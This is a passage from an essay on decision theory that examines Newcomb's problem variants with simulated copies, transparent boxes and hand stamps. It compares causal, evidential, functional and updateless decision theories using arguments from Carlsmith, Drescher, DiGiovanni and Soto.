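Joe Carlsmith discusses a similar case in *Can you control the past*, in which you see a light, which your copy did not see, telling you that the copy has already chosen. He notes that some people who see the light start reasoning that the copy's choice is fixed and they might as well defect, which they wouldn't do with the light off. It is an open question how much your choice then reveals about the copy's, but Carlsmith would take account of any correlation that remained.

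FDT doesn't treat being real as important in itself. Cooper and colleagues point out that theories like FDT treat the chooser as influencing her own act and the prediction at once. An FDT agent should care whether the predictor worked out what she would do with a stamp on her hand. If it did, she should take one box, but if it worked out only what she would do without a stamp, she can let the stamp change her decision and take both.

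A defender of the pact might compare it to an agreement between two friends to split the prize if either wins a lottery, which the winner can't cancel after learning who won. But the friend is still there to claim half, while the copy has no claim on the thousand dollars. Aaronson suggests that the real chooser and the copy have common interests. If they do, the copy would want the real chooser to take the extra thousand once the box was full, and if they don't, the copy still loses nothing when she takes it.

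The defender would do better to ask what terms the parties would have accepted before either looked at her hand. They could have agreed to take one box whatever they saw, or to exempt anyone with a stamp.

| Terms of the pact | Real chooser's winnings if copies have no stamp | Real chooser's winnings if copies have the same stamp |
|---|---|---|
| One box, whatever you see | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
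| One box, unless you see a stamp | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The exception is worth including only if the parties think the chance that the predictor stamps its copies is less than 1 in 1,000. So a chooser who is completely sure about the stamp can take both boxes without breaking the pact the parties should have made. If she has a small doubt, then under the best pact she leaves the thousand.

### Seeing the million

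In one variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent. In the version given in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, the predictor puts in the million if and only if it predicted that the chooser would take one box upon seeing the million. Must a chooser who sees the million leave the $1,000?

In the ordinary problem, you can end up knowing what the opaque box holds while you can still take the other box. Carlsmith imagines that your long-dead great-grandfather predicted your choice and left the boxes in the attic. You carry the opaque box downstairs and open it, leaving the other in the attic. Whatever you find, you could still go back for the thousand dollars, and a good predictor would have considered whether you would.

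On the standard reading, both CDT and EDT recommend taking both boxes when the boxes are transparent. The chooser can already see the million, so her choice gives her no further evidence about it, and taking both boxes gets her $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* points out that people who decide this way end up with only $1,000, because the predictor foresees their choice and leaves the other box empty. The entry says that followers of logical decision theory, a family that includes FDT, take only one box.

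A predictor that uses simulation has to show the copy a full box to find out how the chooser would react to one, so the copy sees a million dollars too. Seeing the million therefore doesn't show that the chooser is real, although the standard reading assumes it does.

Suppose the predictor is perfect and she expects to take both boxes if she sees the million. The real box will then be empty, so the only version of her that ever sees a million is the copy. If she sees one, she can conclude that she is the copy and that taking one box would make the real chooser rich. Suppose instead that she expects to take one box. Both versions of her then see the million, and at even odds her causal margin for one-boxing is

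1/2 × $999,000 − 1/2 × $1,000 = $499,000

The copy's choice is worth $999,000 here rather than $1,000,000, because a real chooser who saw an empty box would take the $1,000 beside it. If the copy cares about the real chooser's winnings, she has a causal reason to take one box, whichever choice she expects to make. If she cares only about money she will receive herself, she should still take both boxes.

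If she may be in a simulation, she might doubt the stated rule, since the predictor could be running a different game that pays people who would take the thousand. That possibility would have to be about as likely as the stated game to cancel her reason for taking one box, and she has no evidence for it.

### Which sights the predictor tests

*Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem* (Drescher 2022) compares predictors that run different simulations. A chooser who can see into the boxes can follow one of four rules: always take one box, always take both, go along with the predictor (one box if she sees the million, both if she doesn't), or defy it (both if she sees the million, one if she doesn't). How much the real chooser earns under each rule depends on what the predictor shows her simulated copy.

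| Chooser's rule | Copy sees a full box | Copy sees an empty box |
|---|---|---|
| Always one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Always both | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Go along | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Defy | $0 | $1,001,000 |

If the predictor simulates only one copy of the player and shows it an empty box, anyone who sees the million knows that she is real. The best rule is then to leave the thousand when the other box is empty and take it when the other box is full. The standard statement of the problem rules out this setup, because the predictor is predicting what she does when she sees the million.

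Drescher also describes a predictor that runs two simulations, one with a full box and one with an empty box. It fills the real box if both copies take one box, leaves it empty if both copies take two, and otherwise uses some default. With two copies and one real chooser, the credence in being simulated is 2/3. The self-sampling and self-indication assumptions, two rival ways of assigning such credences, both give this figure.

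The figure is correct before she looks at the boxes, but she should revise it after she looks. A chooser who always takes one box will see the million in one simulation and again in reality, so if she sees it, her confidence that she is simulated should be only 1/2. If she sees an empty box, she can be certain that she is simulated. Even 1/2 is hundreds of times the confidence that CDT requires for one-boxing.

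In another of Drescher's schemes, the predictor runs a second simulation only if the first doesn't settle the prediction. For example, it might show the first copy a full box and stop if the copy takes only that box. The self-sampling and self-indication assumptions then give different probabilities, but Drescher thinks both exceed 1/2. He concludes that followers of CDT and EDT could both become millionaires with transparent boxes, but he isn't sure that either theory lets a chooser assume she will decide the same way at every stage. If there is only one copy and it sees a full box, CDT doesn't need that assumption, because one-boxing has the higher expected value whatever the other party does.

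Drescher had first tried to get EDT to one-box by adding an earlier stage in which the chooser can deposit $1,001 that she gets back only if she takes one box. Anyone who made the deposit and then took both boxes would end up a dollar down. But if the predictor is perfect, every one-boxer gets the million with or without a deposit, so a follower of EDT who thinks one step at a time has no reason to make the deposit, and even a small fee for making it would deter her. To see a reason for it, she needs to foresee that without the deposit she would take both boxes and get only $1,000.

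### Carlsmith's case against relying on the uncertainty

Carlsmith thinks uncertainty about who you are can't rescue CDT. His first objection is that it gives no reason to one-box to a chooser who cares only about her own money. Saying that the copy ought to care about the real chooser criticises its preferences rather than how it decides, and decision theorists don't usually object to preferences. The objection is fair, but with Newcomb's usual payoffs it applies only to copies that are almost indifferent to the real chooser.

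He has a stronger objection in the twin prisoner's dilemma, where the chooser can know exactly who she is. He would cooperate even with a copy whose values the authorities had changed during copying, provided the two choices remained closely enough linked and the benefit of cooperating was large enough. A causal decision theorist can't explain this by saying that the chooser might be the copy. That explanation is also unavailable when the predictor works from the chooser's genes or from watching many similar people.

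Neal would accept all of this and still defect or take both boxes. So these cases count against the causal view only for someone who already thinks that a chooser who knows she is real should one-box.

Carlsmith also denies that uncertainty about whether he is a simulation explains why one-boxing appeals to him. He imagines practising with Monopoly money as often as he likes. The opaque box is full every time he takes it alone and empty every time he takes both, even if he reaches for one box and grabs the other at the last moment. When the real money arrives, he expects a million from one-boxing and a thousand from two-boxing, without ever considering whether he is a simulation.

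This shows that one-boxing can be attractive for other reasons, but not that those reasons are good. Carlsmith concedes that the practice runs are most persuasive when the predictor can anticipate any whim, which may require an unrealistically detailed model of him. Neal recommends taking one box when the predictor has such a model. The practice runs would also be less reassuring to a chooser who first noticed a stamp on her hand when the real money appeared, because she would never have tested the predictor with a stamp.

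Carlsmith is right that the causal view doesn't support one-boxing in general. To argue that the pact binds a chooser who knows she is real, its defender needs a different theory.

### Choosing as if you hadn't looked

*Updateless choice* means following the rule that looked best before certain information arrived, even after learning it. The usual example is a bet called *counterfactual mugging*. Someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks you for $100. If it lands tails, he pays you $1,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a rule of paying is worth

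1/2 × $1,000 − 1/2 × $100 = $450

Once the coin has landed heads, paying only costs you $100. An updateless chooser pays anyway.

If simulations have no experiences, a chooser who is aware of seeing the million knows that she is real. She then no longer has a causal reason to take one box, and on the standard reading EDT doesn't give her one either. But the predictor still simulated what she would do on seeing the million. Before she looked, she could expect $1,000,000 from a policy of leaving the thousand and $1,000 from a policy of taking it, so an updateless chooser leaves it. She does what the pact requires even though she knows she is real, and she would do the same if she had never made a pact.

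The chooser doesn't have to pretend that she hasn't seen the money. *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing* casts doubt on an approach that requires her to forget that she saw a full box. It states the problem in terms of what she would do if she saw the million, which is a question she can still answer after seeing it.

A critic will ask why the chooser should defer to an earlier self who knew less. One answer is that she is choosing a policy, not a single act, and one-boxing is the policy that makes the most money. DiGiovanni replies that this is true only from the viewpoint of someone who doesn't know what is in the boxes. The chooser does know, so the answer assumes that updateless choice is correct. He adds that people sometimes appeal to updateless choice even when there was no earlier self who could have wanted to bind the later one. A chooser who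 has never doubted that she is real has no earlier self who was unsure of her role.

A supporter can reply that it would be strange for the earlier self to want to bind a later self who has the same aims and better information. If the earlier self does want this, perhaps the later self's way of deciding is flawed. But the predictor gives the two selves different incentives. The earlier self can gain a million by being someone who will leave the thousand, whereas the later self already has the million in front of her.

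Updateless choice also conflicts with what the philosopher William MacAskill calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*, the principle that if you know exactly what each option will bring, you should take the better one. Carlsmith finds the principle attractive but doesn't think it settles the matter. He points out that two-boxers rely on the same idea with an opaque box when they ask what a friend who could see inside would advise. Anyone who one-boxes with an opaque box but not with a transparent one has to explain why seeing the money makes the difference. One of DiGiovanni's readers sketched a version of FDT that treats the two cases differently, because certainty about the contents overrides the link between the chooser and the prediction.

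Carlsmith is more troubled by which earlier viewpoint should count. He asks whether people should follow policies they would have chosen as children, perhaps while they belonged to a religion they have since rejected. The right viewpoint may be one that nobody ever occupied, that of someone who knows about the predictor but not what is in the box. The pact at least has a natural candidate in the moment just before the chooser looks, which both parties go through.

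### Deciding in advance what to ignore

Martín Soto argued in 2024 that the trade-off between using information and ignoring it is unavoidable. Suppose counterfactual mugging depended on whether the trillionth digit of pi is odd or even, instead of on a coin. Someone who expected to be offered this bet would have a reason not to let the digit affect her choice, though knowing it might help her in other decisions. She can't avoid this trade-off by learning everything and then deciding what to use, because what she has learned would influence that decision.

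Soto is mainly concerned with bargaining, particularly between very advanced AI systems. He uses the game of chicken, where each player wants the other to back down and a collision is the worst result for both. A player who waits to see what the other does can always avoid a collision, but a rival who knows this will refuse to back down. The player who waits might therefore do better by committing before she learns anything. If both players reason that way, they collide. Soto compares early commitments to risky bets that succeed only if one's first beliefs were right.

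Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent never needs to avoid learning. It reacts to new information as its past self would have wanted, so the information can't harm it. Soto agreed that a good updateless rule can make later acts depend on later discoveries. But the agent must decide beforehand which discoveries to act on, and no test for choosing them works for every set of starting beliefs. Agents who start with different beliefs may choose different discoveries and fail to coordinate.

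That problem is much smaller for the pact. The real chooser and her copy start with the same beliefs, so they will draw the line in the same place, though both could still be wrong about whether the copy has a stamp.

Another commenter questioned Soto's claim that CDT and EDT are unstable because their followers want to commit to paying the mugger but don't pay on heads. The commenter argued that a chooser is consistent if she foresees that she won't pay and plans accordingly. Soto replied that he calls a theory stable if its followers never benefit from being able to commit themselves. The commenter thought this begged the question, since the dispute is about whether needing commitments is a fault. A two-boxer could say the same about the pact. She always expected to take the thousand if she learned that she was real, so she is consistent when she takes it.

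As a compromise, a third commenter proposed being updateless about what one observes but using whatever one works out by thinking. People would then never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly, though they would lose some bets like the one about pi. Soto doubted that there is a sharp line between observing and calculating, and warned that other agents might not accept the compromise. In the pact, the line is fairly clear. The chooser sees both the stamp and the million, so she would keep to the rule that looked best before she saw them. But if she found a mistake in the argument for that rule while standing in front of the boxes, she could act on it, and a copy that had reasoned as far as she had would have found the same mistake.
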